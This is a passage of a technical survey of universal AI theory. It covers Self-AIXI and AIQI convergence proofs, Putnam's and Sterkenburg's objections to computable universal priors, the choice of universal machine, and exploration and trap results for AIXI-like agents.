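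Small improvements should accumulate. The chosen action is at least as good as the predicted behaviour, and it becomes new data for the policy mixture, so the agent comes to predict the improved behaviour and then improves on that. Once the predictions are accurate, no change to a single action would help. By a standard result in decision theory, a policy is optimal if no change to a single action can improve it in any situation. Catt and colleagues use this to prove that the value of Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. In their small experiments with computable approximations of both agents, the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

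The weak point is "in any situation", because an agent learns to predict itself only in situations that it gets into. In the two-button example, suppose Self-AIXI expects to go back to A if B gives no reward. If B does give a reward, it expects to keep pressing B with probability s and otherwise to return to A for good. Trying B then beats pressing A throughout only if m is greater than 1 + 3/s. This threshold is 4 steps when s is 1, the same as AIXI's, but 7 when s is a half and 31 when s is a tenth. When s is zero, the agent never tries B, so it never gets the data that would correct its mistaken prediction about itself. If it did try B and got a reward, it would certainly press B again, since that would then be the better action.

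Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They assume that the true environment is in the mixture over environments, that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the mixture over policies, and that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". This last condition concerns the agent's shortfall, the gap between the reward it expects and the most it could get from where it is. Eventually, the shortfall after the least favourable next action must on average be at most slightly larger than the shortfall after the action the agent takes. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, "slightly larger" means less than about 1.01 times as large. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases.

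Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, is unconvinced. He objects that the Self-AIXI paper gives no example of a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own, though he thinks this is easy to fix. His more serious objection is that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". He gives the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer but isn't sure it would choose to swim once in the water, so it may never jump in and find out. The condition amounts to assuming the agent already knows it would swim. Wyeth offered a clearer theorem based on self-trust but has since marked its proof as broken.

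### Repairing the proof, and doing without a world model

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair the result by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action at a small fixed rate. Every short series of actions then has some chance of occurring at every point, so the agent can't stay wrong forever about what would follow. It will eventually jump into the water and discover that it can swim. Kim and Lee prove, without the off-policy condition, that the agent's expected reward eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable from its position. The margin depends on the rate of random actions. This guarantee doesn't protect the agent from irreversible harm, because an agent that can't swim will also eventually jump in, and the best reward achievable from its position will then be very low.

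Their paper's main subject is a different agent, AIQI, which has no world model and never predicts what it will see. It uses Bayesian learning to predict directly how much reward it will collect over the coming steps if it takes a given action now, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Under the same kind of assumptions, Kim and Lee prove that AIQI also comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour in the long run. So an agent does not strictly need to predict sense data to act well, even in theory.

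The theorem's result holds in the long run, which may be very long. Suppose there are two actions, each reward counts for 10% less than the one before it, and the margin is a tenth of the largest possible value. The theorem then requires the rate of random actions to be at most one in a thousand. The proof relies on accurate predictions for departures from the agent's usual behaviour that last nearly forty steps, and the probability of the agent making a particular one of these may be below 10^-120. An agent whose hypotheses generalise well could learn far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

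AIQI also has a limitation that counts in favour of world models. Suppose the agent has to learn from a record of someone else's behaviour, such as the games of a weak chess player. AIQI would learn how much reward followed each move when the weak player played the rest of the game, so it would avoid an opening that wins only with skilful play afterwards. An agent with a model of the game could work out the skilful continuation. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even where some policy learns to act optimally from the same record. By Hutter's theorem, AIXI succeeds whenever any policy does. A world model lets an agent evaluate behaviour that nobody has tried, provided that the model's predictions for that behaviour are right.

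### The case as its defenders now put it

In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues argue that the work on Self-AIXI and AIQI shows that most of what AIXI does could in principle move from the planner into the predictor. They combine this with an argument about large language models. Developers train these models to minimize log loss when predicting text, and the theorems on Solomonoff induction use the same score. In their view, a large enough model trained on varied enough data could count as an approximation of universal prediction within limited resources, and the approximation would improve with scale. AIXI's recipe for a general agent would be to add explicit planning to this predictor, including search at the time of use.

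They claim only that this gives "some theoretical justification" for the way developers now build AI systems, and they say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They leave open how closely the software that turns language models into agents matches the ideal, and to what extent models further trained with rewards learn to make decisions without explicit search. Current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. They also concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Nobody has yet derived practical algorithms from it that scale, and they compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't include instructions for building an engine.

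The report doesn't give enough support for the step from predictor to planner. The convergence proofs for Self-AIXI and AIQI cover agents that learn from the results of their own actions, but a language model is first trained on records of what people wrote and did. This resembles learning from the weak player's chess games, where AIQI's guarantee fails. AIXI's guarantee still holds there, but only for classes of environments in which some policy could learn to act optimally from the same record.

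## The objection that no universal prior can be used

No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, so a real system has to approximate them with fewer hypotheses and less time. Arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam, Tom Sterkenburg and Sven Neth indicate that every usable approximation loses the guarantee that made the universal prior attractive, because any method that a computer can carry out fails on some computable pattern, however many resources it has.

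### Putnam's argument

In 1963, Putnam argued against Carnap's inductive logic, which had also been Solomonoff's starting point. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* describes two conditions that Putnam set for a "cleverest possible" learning machine. The machine should eventually detect every pattern that a program can produce, meaning that from some point on it always gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half. It should also be computable, since a rule that nobody can carry out is not a method. Putnam proved that no machine meets both conditions.

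For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor predicts badly. Each new bit is one to which the predictor, given the bits so far, assigns a probability of at most one half. If there is a tie, the new bit is 0. This procedure is a program only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is computable. The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit per step, while the program that generates the sequence predicts it without any loss.

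One of the simplest sequences, alternating 0s and 1s, defeats Laplace's rule. Each bit is the one the rule considers less likely, with ties going to 0. The rule starts with a tie, so the first bit is 0. It then assigns probability 1/3 to a 1, so the second bit is 1. The counts are now equal, so the third bit is 0. After 010, the rule assigns probability 2/5 to a 1, so the fourth bit is 1, and the alternation continues forever.

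The mixture of three hypotheses from the worked example predicts alternation well but fails on a 1 followed by endless zeros. It gives a first bit of 0 a probability of 0.60, so Putnam's construction makes the first bit 1. That rules out both alternating hypotheses and leaves the fair coin, which gives every later bit a probability of one half. Adding this sequence as a fourth hypothesis makes a new computable predictor, but Putnam's construction then produces another sequence that the new predictor fails on.

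Carnap did not accept that a method has to detect every computable pattern. Putnam had argued that an adequate theory of induction must allow for laws such as one that makes the prime-numbered positions red, because existing scientific methods could establish them. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He cared only about laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it.

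Putnam believed that scientists escape his proof because they invent theories. His preferred method accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and it eventually settles on any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Sterkenburg objects that this only moves the difficulty to where the hypotheses come from. If a program generates them, Putnam's proof applies to the program and the method together, and a Bayesian learner could equally use hypotheses that come from human creativity.

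Another response is to stop assuming that the world is computable and ask only for a method that does about as well as any method people could build. A mixture of all such methods seems to meet this standard, because the bound on excess loss holds against every predictor in the mixture, on every sequence. But people can build only computable methods, and by Putnam's proof a mixture of all of them is not computable, so people could not build it.

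### Levin's larger class

Mixing all computable predictors is difficult because they are hard to list. Some programs never finish calculating a prediction, and no program can separate all of these from the rest. Levin included them, because a computer can list every program if it doesn't have to exclude the ones that may never finish. His class contains all the hypotheses that the listed programs define.

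An example with whole numbers shows why this blocks Putnam's kind of argument. Suppose a list contains every program that takes a whole number and either returns a whole number or runs forever. We can define a new program that, given n, runs the nth program on n and adds 1. This program is also in the list, say in place 500. If it returned a result for 500, that result would have to equal itself plus 1, which is impossible, so it runs forever on that input. There would be a contradiction only if every program in the list always finished. In the same way, Levin's class can contain a mixture of all its members.

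A computer can also approximate the probabilities of this mixture. It runs all programs in parallel, and whenever one prints output that begins with x, the computer adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x), the universal prior's probability for x. However, there is no general way to tell how far the total still is from M(x) at any stage.

A prediction, however, is a ratio. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), and both totals keep rising as more programs are found. Suppose the programs found so far have a total weight of 1/8 for x1 and 1/4 for x, so the prediction is 1/2. If we then find a program of weight 1/4 that continues x with a 0, the prediction falls to 1/4. If we find another of weight 1/4 that continues x with a 1, the prediction returns to 1/2. Such a quantity is called limit computable, which means that a program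 can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value. The guesses may move away from that value before they settle, and there is no general way to tell when they have settled.

A cleverer calculation would not help, because no program can approach the predictions with guesses that only rise. Sterkenburg proves this by contradiction. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence, writing ones until its guess for the probability of another 1 exceeds one half. This must happen eventually, because the sequence of all ones is computable and the predictor converges on it. Since the guesses only rise towards the true prediction, that prediction also exceeds one half. We then write a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictor should converge on it, but it gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often.

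Counting all limit-computable methods as usable would not answer the objection either. Putnam's construction turns any limit-computable predictor into a limit-computable sequence that defeats it, and Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputability.

Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop refining the estimate at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule decides, a computer can't carry out the procedure. Sterkenburg adds that someone who accepts an uncomputable ideal doesn't need Levin's class. The plain mixture of all computable probability distributions is simpler to define and also converges on every computable source.

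AIXI is even further from being computable. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that it is not limit computable, because a program may never settle on which action is best. With a finite horizon, the program can make guesses that converge to the value of each action. But if two actions have exactly the same value, the higher guess may keep switching between them forever. Leike and Hutter showed that a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best is limit computable. For example, an agent that switches only when the guess for another action is higher by at least 0.01 changes its choice only finitely many times.

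### The choice of machine

Even someone who could compute a universal prior would have to choose one, because each universal machine defines its own. Under the invariance theorem, an object's complexities on two machines differ by at most the length of a program that translates between the machines, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that program can be.

A particular photograph can have a complexity of a million bits on one universal machine, U, and 1 bit on another, V. V starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, V prints the photograph. If it is 1, V runs the rest of its input as a program for U. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit in front.

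The same trick can reverse the ranking of two hypotheses. In the worked example, "alternate for ever" had 5 bits and "alternate for six bits, then all ones" had 12. Let U be the machine used in that example, and let V be a machine that runs the 12-bit hypothesis if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise runs the remaining bits as a program for U. Suppose the data 010101 rule out all other hypotheses.

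| | Machine U | Machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Length of "alternate for ever" | 5 bits | 6 bits |
| Length of "alternate for six bits, then all ones" | 12 bits | 1 bit |
| Probability after 010101 that the next bit is 0 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Log loss on the first six bits | 5.0 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Log loss on the seventh bit, if it is 0 | 0.01 bits | 5.0 bits |

If the seventh bit is 0, the total losses are almost the same, 5 bits with U and 6 with V, because V needs one extra bit to run a program for U. But with U nearly all the loss comes early, while with V most of it comes on the seventh bit, when the predictor gives almost all the probability to a 1. The small difference in totals doesn't help a planner whose plan depends on the seventh bit. V could instead have built in "alternate for a million bits, then all ones", and the predictor's one confident mistake would then come after a million correct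 predictions.

The usual defence is that such disagreements fade as data accumulates. Every universal prior dominates every other, so the predictions of any two converge with probability 1 on data from a computable source. Sterkenburg points out that they never converge on some sequences, but a computable source has probability 0 of producing one of these.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sees no principled way to choose the most natural machine. He quotes Solomonoff, who long thought the dependence on a machine was "a serious flaw" and looked for an objective choice. Solomonoff later accepted the choice as an unavoidable and subjective way of putting prior information into the method.

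### Neth's dilemma

Neth's dilemma, which Sterkenburg summarises, is that the defender's answers to the two objections are incompatible. The first answer is that the choice of machine doesn't matter much because universal priors converge. The second is that uncomputability doesn't matter much because computers can approximate these priors.

Universal priors converge because each gives positive probability to every computable sequence. A computable approximation gives probability zero to at least one such sequence, the one Putnam's construction builds from it, and another approximation may miss a different one. For example, Laplace's rule is computable and gives probability zero to endless alternation. A predictor that puts half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on "alternate for ever" is also computable, but gives that sequence a probability of at least one half. On 010101…, the mixture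 soon gives each bit a probability near one, while Laplace's rule stays near one half, so their predictions never converge. If an approximation has an odd bias that comes from its choice of machine, more data may therefore never remove it.

The defender could respond by accepting only approximations that give probability zero to the same sequences. The predictions of two mixtures with different weights over the same thousand programs converge on any data that one of those programs generates. But everyone who uses these mixtures has ruled out the same computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

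The defender could also say that the agent really believes the universal prior and uses the approximation only for calculation, as an engineer might use 3.14 for pi. But the engineer knows that 3.14 is within 0.002 of pi and can calculate pi as accurately as she needs. Limit-computable predictions come with no such error bound. It is also unclear in what sense a physical machine could believe an uncomputable prior when a computable one accounts for everything it does.

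The dilemma refutes the claim that a computable approximation is as objective as the ideal is supposed to be, but it doesn't show that any particular approximation predicts badly.

### Dominance without simplicity

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity makes the universal prior reliable. His 2016 paper examines an argument he finds in much of the literature, that Solomonoff's predictors prefer data with short descriptions, that these predictors are reliable, and that a preference for simplicity therefore leads to the truth. But these predictors are also the universal mixtures over Levin's class, so the argument can be restated without mentioning simplicity. Its conclusion is then that a predictor which assumes the data come from a source in Levin's class is reliable if that assumption is true. A Bayesian mixture over any other countable class has the same guarantee for that class.

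In Levin's definition, the machine's input comes from tosses of a fair coin, so shorter programs have more weight. If the coin instead landed on 1 nine times in ten, the eight-bit program 11111111 would have more weight (0.43) than the four-bit program 0000 (0.0001). Yet Sterkenburg notes that every prior that a fair coin defines on one universal machine is also the prior that this biased coin defines on another. Hutter argues separately for the weights 2^-K on the grounds that other priors can improve on their bounds only slightly. His argument doesn't depend on the coin, but its constants depend on the machine.

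Sterkenburg also claims that every computable predictor approximates some universal one. For example, some universal machine gives a one-bit code to a predictor that always expects the recent pattern to break, and codes of more than a thousand bits to every other hypothesis. An approximation limited to codes of up to a thousand bits then contains only that predictor, though raising the limit would eventually recover a universal prior. We therefore can't infer how well a system predicts from the fact that it approximates Solomonoff induction. Anyone who claims that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction needs evidence about their particular bias towards simplicity.

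### The ideal as a standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. Sterkenburg compares this to the view in epistemology that norms no real person could satisfy can still be worth approaching. He objects that there are infinitely many universal priors to approach, that the theory gives no guidance on which approximations are better in the short term, and that every approximation loses universal reliability.

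Approximations still keep part of the guarantee. A computable mixture over a finite list of predictors satisfies the bound on excess loss against each of them, on every sequence. With a thousand predictors of equal weight, the excess is at most 10 bits, and with a million it is at most 20. The practical lesson is that adding hypotheses reduces accuracy very little, even if it requires a lot more computation. Sterkenburg thinks this amounts to telling people to include as many hypotheses as possible, and asks "did we need all this math for that?" He thinks designers would do better to accept that every usable method has a bias and to think hard about which bias suits their data.

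Defenders can also argue that some machines are more natural than others. The machine with the built-in photograph can run an ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the one with the photograph. Defenders might therefore prefer machines that others can simulate with short programs. Markus Müller tried to make this idea precise in 2010 but, according to Sterkenburg, concluded that neither his approach nor any similar one could completely remove the dependence on the choice of machine.

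Even without a single best machine, a reasonable choice may do little harm if there are enough data. If the translators between ordinary programming languages are 100,000 bits long, the total losses of the corresponding universal priors differ by at most about 100,000 bits, while a single frame from the robot's webcam contains 66 million bits. This is a good reply when the data bear on the question, but predictions about the button that nobody has pressed still depend on the weights set by the choice of machine.

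### Versions with limits on time

Two proposals avoid uncomputability by including computational limits in their definitions. One is Hutter's AIXItl, which searches for proofs instead of calculating the universal mixture. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first goes through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs of up to l bits that are proved never to overestimate their expected reward under the universal mixture. At each step, it runs each of these programs for up to t units of time and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, AIXItl would always follow a program that output an enormous estimate, whatever reward its actions earned.

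The preparatory stage takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, so adding thirty bits to that length multiplies the time by about a billion. Each later step then takes another t × 2^l units. The guarantee covers only programs with a short enough proof. AIXItl never uses a program without such a proof, however good the program is, and it may choose a worse program over one whose estimates are far too low.

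Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, keeps the mixture but gives less weight to slow programs. Its definition divides the calculation into phases. In phase i, each program of L ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−L) steps. The phase takes about 2^i steps, and its results get weight 2^-i. If a program takes twice as long to print the data, it first succeeds one phase later and so gets half the weight. Schmidhuber argues that whatever process produced the data probably had limited resources.

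The speed prior is computable because all the phases after the nth have a total weight of at most 2^-n, so a computer can stop after phase n with a known limit on the remaining error. Computing it still takes an enormous number of steps. If the best program for the data has 100 bits and needs a million steps, it first succeeds in phase 120 and contributes about 2^-219 to the total. To reduce the possible error to 1% of that contribution, the computer has to continue to phase 226, which takes around 10^68 steps.

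Putnam's construction also defeats the speed prior, but the sequence it builds is very slow to compute because each new bit requires running the speed prior. On a sequence whose program has L bits and takes T steps, the speed prior's total log loss is at most about 2L + log₂ T. If T grows in proportion to the length of the data, each doubling of the data raises this bound by only one bit, so the average loss per prediction shrinks towards zero. If T doubles with every new bit, the bound rises by one bit per prediction, which is no better than guessing. The speed prior therefore has no useful guarantee for patterns that take exponentially long to compute, but this matters little for an agent that could never finish computing them in time.

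### Whether an unattainable ideal can guide a choice

It remains disputed whether a usable method improves as it gets closer to the ideal. Doubling an approximation's time limit might add the program that generated the data, or it might add a thousand useless ones. Until the approximation includes the right program or a good substitute, it has no guarantee of predicting well. A defender can reply that each enlargement worsens prediction by at most a known number of bits and may improve it by far more, so it is worth making whenever there is computing power to spare.

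Sterkenburg could accept this and still ask which hypotheses to add first, since every real system has room for only a few. Under the universal prior, the shortest come first, but which ones are shortest depends on the machine. A designer might choose a machine on which the patterns in our world have short programs. That is probably a good choice, but it relies on knowledge of the world that a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

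## The objection that the agent never learns what untried actions do

An agent's data depend on its actions, unlike a predictor's. If its prior makes an action look bad, the agent may never take that action, and then nothing it observes can show that the prior was wrong.

### Convergence covers only the actions taken

Bayesian updating doesn't change the relative weights of two environments that make the same predictions for every action the agent has taken, even if their predictions for other actions differ. AIXI's predictions therefore converge to the truth only on-policy, meaning for the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns the true value of its own behaviour but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

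In the two-button example, trying B was worthwhile whenever more than four steps remained. Suppose we add a third environment, E3, in which A pays 0.5 as before but pressing B ends all reward for good. E3 gets weight 0.2, and the other two shrink in proportion, E1 to 0.64 and E2 to 0.16. Trying B once and then choosing the better button was worth 0.6m − 0.4 over m steps. It is now worth that much with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2:

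0.8 × (0.6m − 0.4) = 0.48m − 0.32

Pressing A throughout is worth 0.5m, which is more at every horizon. Smaller weights for E3 only delay the experiment, but a weight of one sixth is enough to prevent it.

| Weight of E3 | Trying B is worthwhile if m is greater than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 34 |
| 0.16 | 84 |
| 1/6 or more | never |

So the agent presses A. It receives 0.5, as all three environments predicted, and the weights stay at 0.64, 0.16 and 0.2, even after a million presses. If E2 is the true environment, the agent has by then predicted every percept perfectly but earned 500,000 when it could have earned a million.

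### A prior that enforces any policy

Leike and Hutter showed that a universal prior can have this effect for any computable policy π, such as "always press A" or "do nothing". They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and construct an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives the same percepts as ξ with the same probabilities. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is:

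ξ' = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number

This mixture is still universal because ξ gives some weight to every computable environment. ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so their shares of the total weight do not change. If ε is 0.01, ν has about 99% and ξ about 1%.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its average reward, weighted so that later rewards count for less. Departing from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value is at most about 0.0099. The value of following π is whatever ξ predicts. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary doctrine to avoid a "hell" without reward.

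A small enough ε brings AIXI's value within any chosen margin of π's in every environment. If the agent counts rewards over only a fixed number of steps, then for any given policy, even an uncomputable one, some universal prior makes the agent follow it exactly. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets only every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π earns an average of one third per step, less than it would earn by tossing a coin. An AIXI that counts only the next reward would still predict well, since a threat about later rewards has no effect on it. In pure prediction, a change of machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, but AIXI's loss has no such limit because it recurs at every step.

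Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, another bad prior, scrambles the agent's first m actions with random bits before the environment receives them. The agent's choice of actions then has no effect on what it expects, so every policy is optimal for an agent that considers only those m steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, from acting at all.

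These results also weaken the claim that AIXI is optimal. On the Legg-Hutter measure, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different universal prior, and for some universal priors "do nothing" scores close to the maximum. Pareto optimality does not set AIXI apart either, because every policy is Pareto optimal among the computable environments. To see why, take any policy π and a rival that earns more in some environment, and consider a history after which the two first act differently. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after π's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it is not at least as good everywhere. Hutter, who invented AIXI, concludes with Leike that it is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

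### Whether such priors need an odd machine

A defender can reply that nobody would choose a machine with a built-in doctrine, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. They hope the results will help in the search for natural ones. But it is hard to exclude the dogmatic machine by a general rule. It can run an ordinary machine's programs with log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. An ordinary machine can simulate it with a program that mainly has to describe an ordinary universal machine, π and ε. If π is as simple as "always press A", the translators in both directions are short. A rule that allowed only machines with short translators would therefore allow the dogmatic machine, although it would exclude the indifference prior for long horizons, which needs m extra bits.

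The defender has a better argument about ordinary machines, where the program for "leaving π ends all reward" is about as long as the program for "leaving π brings full reward", so the prior gives the two hypotheses similar weights. But an agent that already earns 0.9 per step could gain only 0.1 per step by leaving π and could lose 0.9, so equal weights would still keep it from experimenting.

A more general result doesn't depend on the machine. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for learning to act, both based on the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value achievable from its current position. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent closes this gap in the long run, in every environment of a given class. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent closes it on average over time, so it may keep making serious mistakes forever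 if they become rare enough. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, refuted this in 2010 and extended the result to every fixed prior. The proof's key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of this. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving 1 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting steps. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before.

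At first, the value of trying the uncertain action once is at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, and the value of staying with the safe action is 0.5. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" is then 102/103 and the value of another try is at most 0.46. The agent therefore makes at most one attempt from step 100 onwards. If the action starts to give reward after the last attempt, the agent gets half the available reward forever. This happens even though the prior is not perverse, because discounting leaves the agent too little time to benefit from further tests.

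Orseau's result covers the class of all computable environments, so it doesn't contradict Hutter's guarantee for environments in which the agent can always return to where it was. Leike and Hutter note that this guarantee meets the strong standard if the agent's horizon grows without limit.

### Forcing the agent to explore

The simplest way to make AIXI explore more is to add random actions, but Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that takes them at a declining rate can miss effects that become visible more and more rarely. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp plans its experiments instead. It calculates its expected information gain, which is roughly how much it expects the weights of its hypotheses to change. When this exceeds a threshold that falls over time, BayesExp spends a stretch of steps learning as much as it can. Otherwise it plans for reward as AIXI does. If the prior has finite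 uncertainty, there is a finite amount to learn, so these stretches become rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal under any choice of machine if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

The strong standard is harder to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can meet it in all deterministic computable environments, if the agent's discounting of future rewards is computable. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. But a second environment is the same except that "down" gives 1 forever once the agent has chosen it enough times in a row. The agent has the same experience in both, so it never finds the better reward. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that an agent can avoid this problem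 by exploring at random moments. The paper's agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it meets the strong standard in all computable environments, provided its horizon stays bounded.

In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter instead use an optimistic agent, which acts on the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the data. In the two-button example, it would act on E2 and press B. Sunehag and Hutter obtain convergence and bounds on the number of errors for agents that consider a limited set of hypotheses.

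### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and needs no separate rule for when to explore. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a version that repeats two steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the policy that would be optimal in that environment for one effective horizon, which is enough steps to cover nearly all the future reward the agent cares about.

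With E1, E2 and E3, the agent has a 0.16 probability of drawing E2 on each draw, and it presses B when it does. The weights don't change until it presses B, so the probability that it presses B within twenty draws is about 97%. Under the same prior, AIXI would never press B.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. In every environment of a countable class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value achievable from its position shrinks to zero. The agent can still make infinitely many bad mistakes, but their probability shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true environment, and it gives no rate at which the gap shrinks. Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because in some environments it keeps starting a useless detour and completes it when it should turn back.

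They also prove a result about regret, which is the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. The average regret per step shrinks to zero if the agent's horizon grows more slowly than its age and the environment is recoverable. In a recoverable environment, an agent that has followed even the worst policy can switch to the best one and lose less and less by having started late. Recoverability is a demanding condition. If each reward counts for a constant percentage less than the one before, the horizon doesn't grow, and the environment has to allow ever faster recovery.

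Thompson sampling can learn to act well without learning what every action does. It tests only policies that would be optimal in some environment it considers possible, and Leike and colleagues note that in some classes of environments this doesn't lead to correct predictions about actions the agent doesn't take (off-policy predictions). It can also explore too much. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.999, one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 plays, a Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and earns 1 less than it would by always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines on average and earns about 500 less.

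### Agents that want knowledge

Laurent Orseau proposed a more direct solution, replacing the reward with knowledge. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an agent that maximises entropy, a measure of unpredictability, gets distracted by noise, much like one with a novelty bonus. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore designed an agent that maximises expected information gain. They prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI fails to do. It also ignores noise and avoids inescapable traps.

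The knowledge-seeking agent is indifferent to reward, so a trap is bad for it only because it prevents further learning. In the three-environment example, the agent learns nothing by pressing A. Pressing B and then A identifies the true environment, which gives about 1.3 bits of information. There is nothing else to learn, so the agent presses B, even though that may end all reward. Accurate off-policy predictions are therefore possible in principle, but the experiments they require may risk too much reward for a planner that seeks it.

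### Traps

E2 and E3 give identical percepts until the agent presses B. Over 100 steps, always pressing A earns 50 in both. Pressing B first and then taking the best available actions earns 100 in E2 and nothing in E3. An agent that is certain to discover the reward in E2 is therefore certain to lose all further reward in E3, and no method of exploration can avoid this.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the true environment never allows the agent to approach the maximum possible value. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or permanently lose any recognisable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. They consider incapacitation a serious loss too, because almost any capable agent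 in the real world has the means to destroy itself.

The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it tried some course of action only ten times, although the opportunity kept coming back. Another computable environment is identical except that the eleventh attempt brings maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes the eleventh attempt isn't optimal in that environment, so the agent has to make it, and the same applies to every later attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.004%. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, and Cohen and colleagues say that BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all end up destroyed or incapacitated.

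The formal standards don't count this as failure because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, and in an inescapable trap without reward every policy is equally good. Lattimore and Hutter had already noted that an agent that walks into a "hell" counts as optimal once it is there. On this view, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks less like a defect, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it, even though he might have been missing out on something wonderful.

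Someone could object that the theorem applies only to agents that take every computable world seriously, including worlds whose laws change tomorrow. An agent that rules out such worlds doesn't have to try everything, but it still has to decide which risks are worth taking, and a Bayesian agent's decision depends on its prior. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asks why the lesson isn't simply to prefer Bayesian optimality. The reply is that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so Bayesian optimality doesn't guarantee a sensible balance between learning and safety.

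### Learning from safe tests and from others

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never experiments on its own. When it expects to learn enough from a mentor, perhaps a human, it lets the mentor choose the actions for a while. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. In a small simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents they tested.

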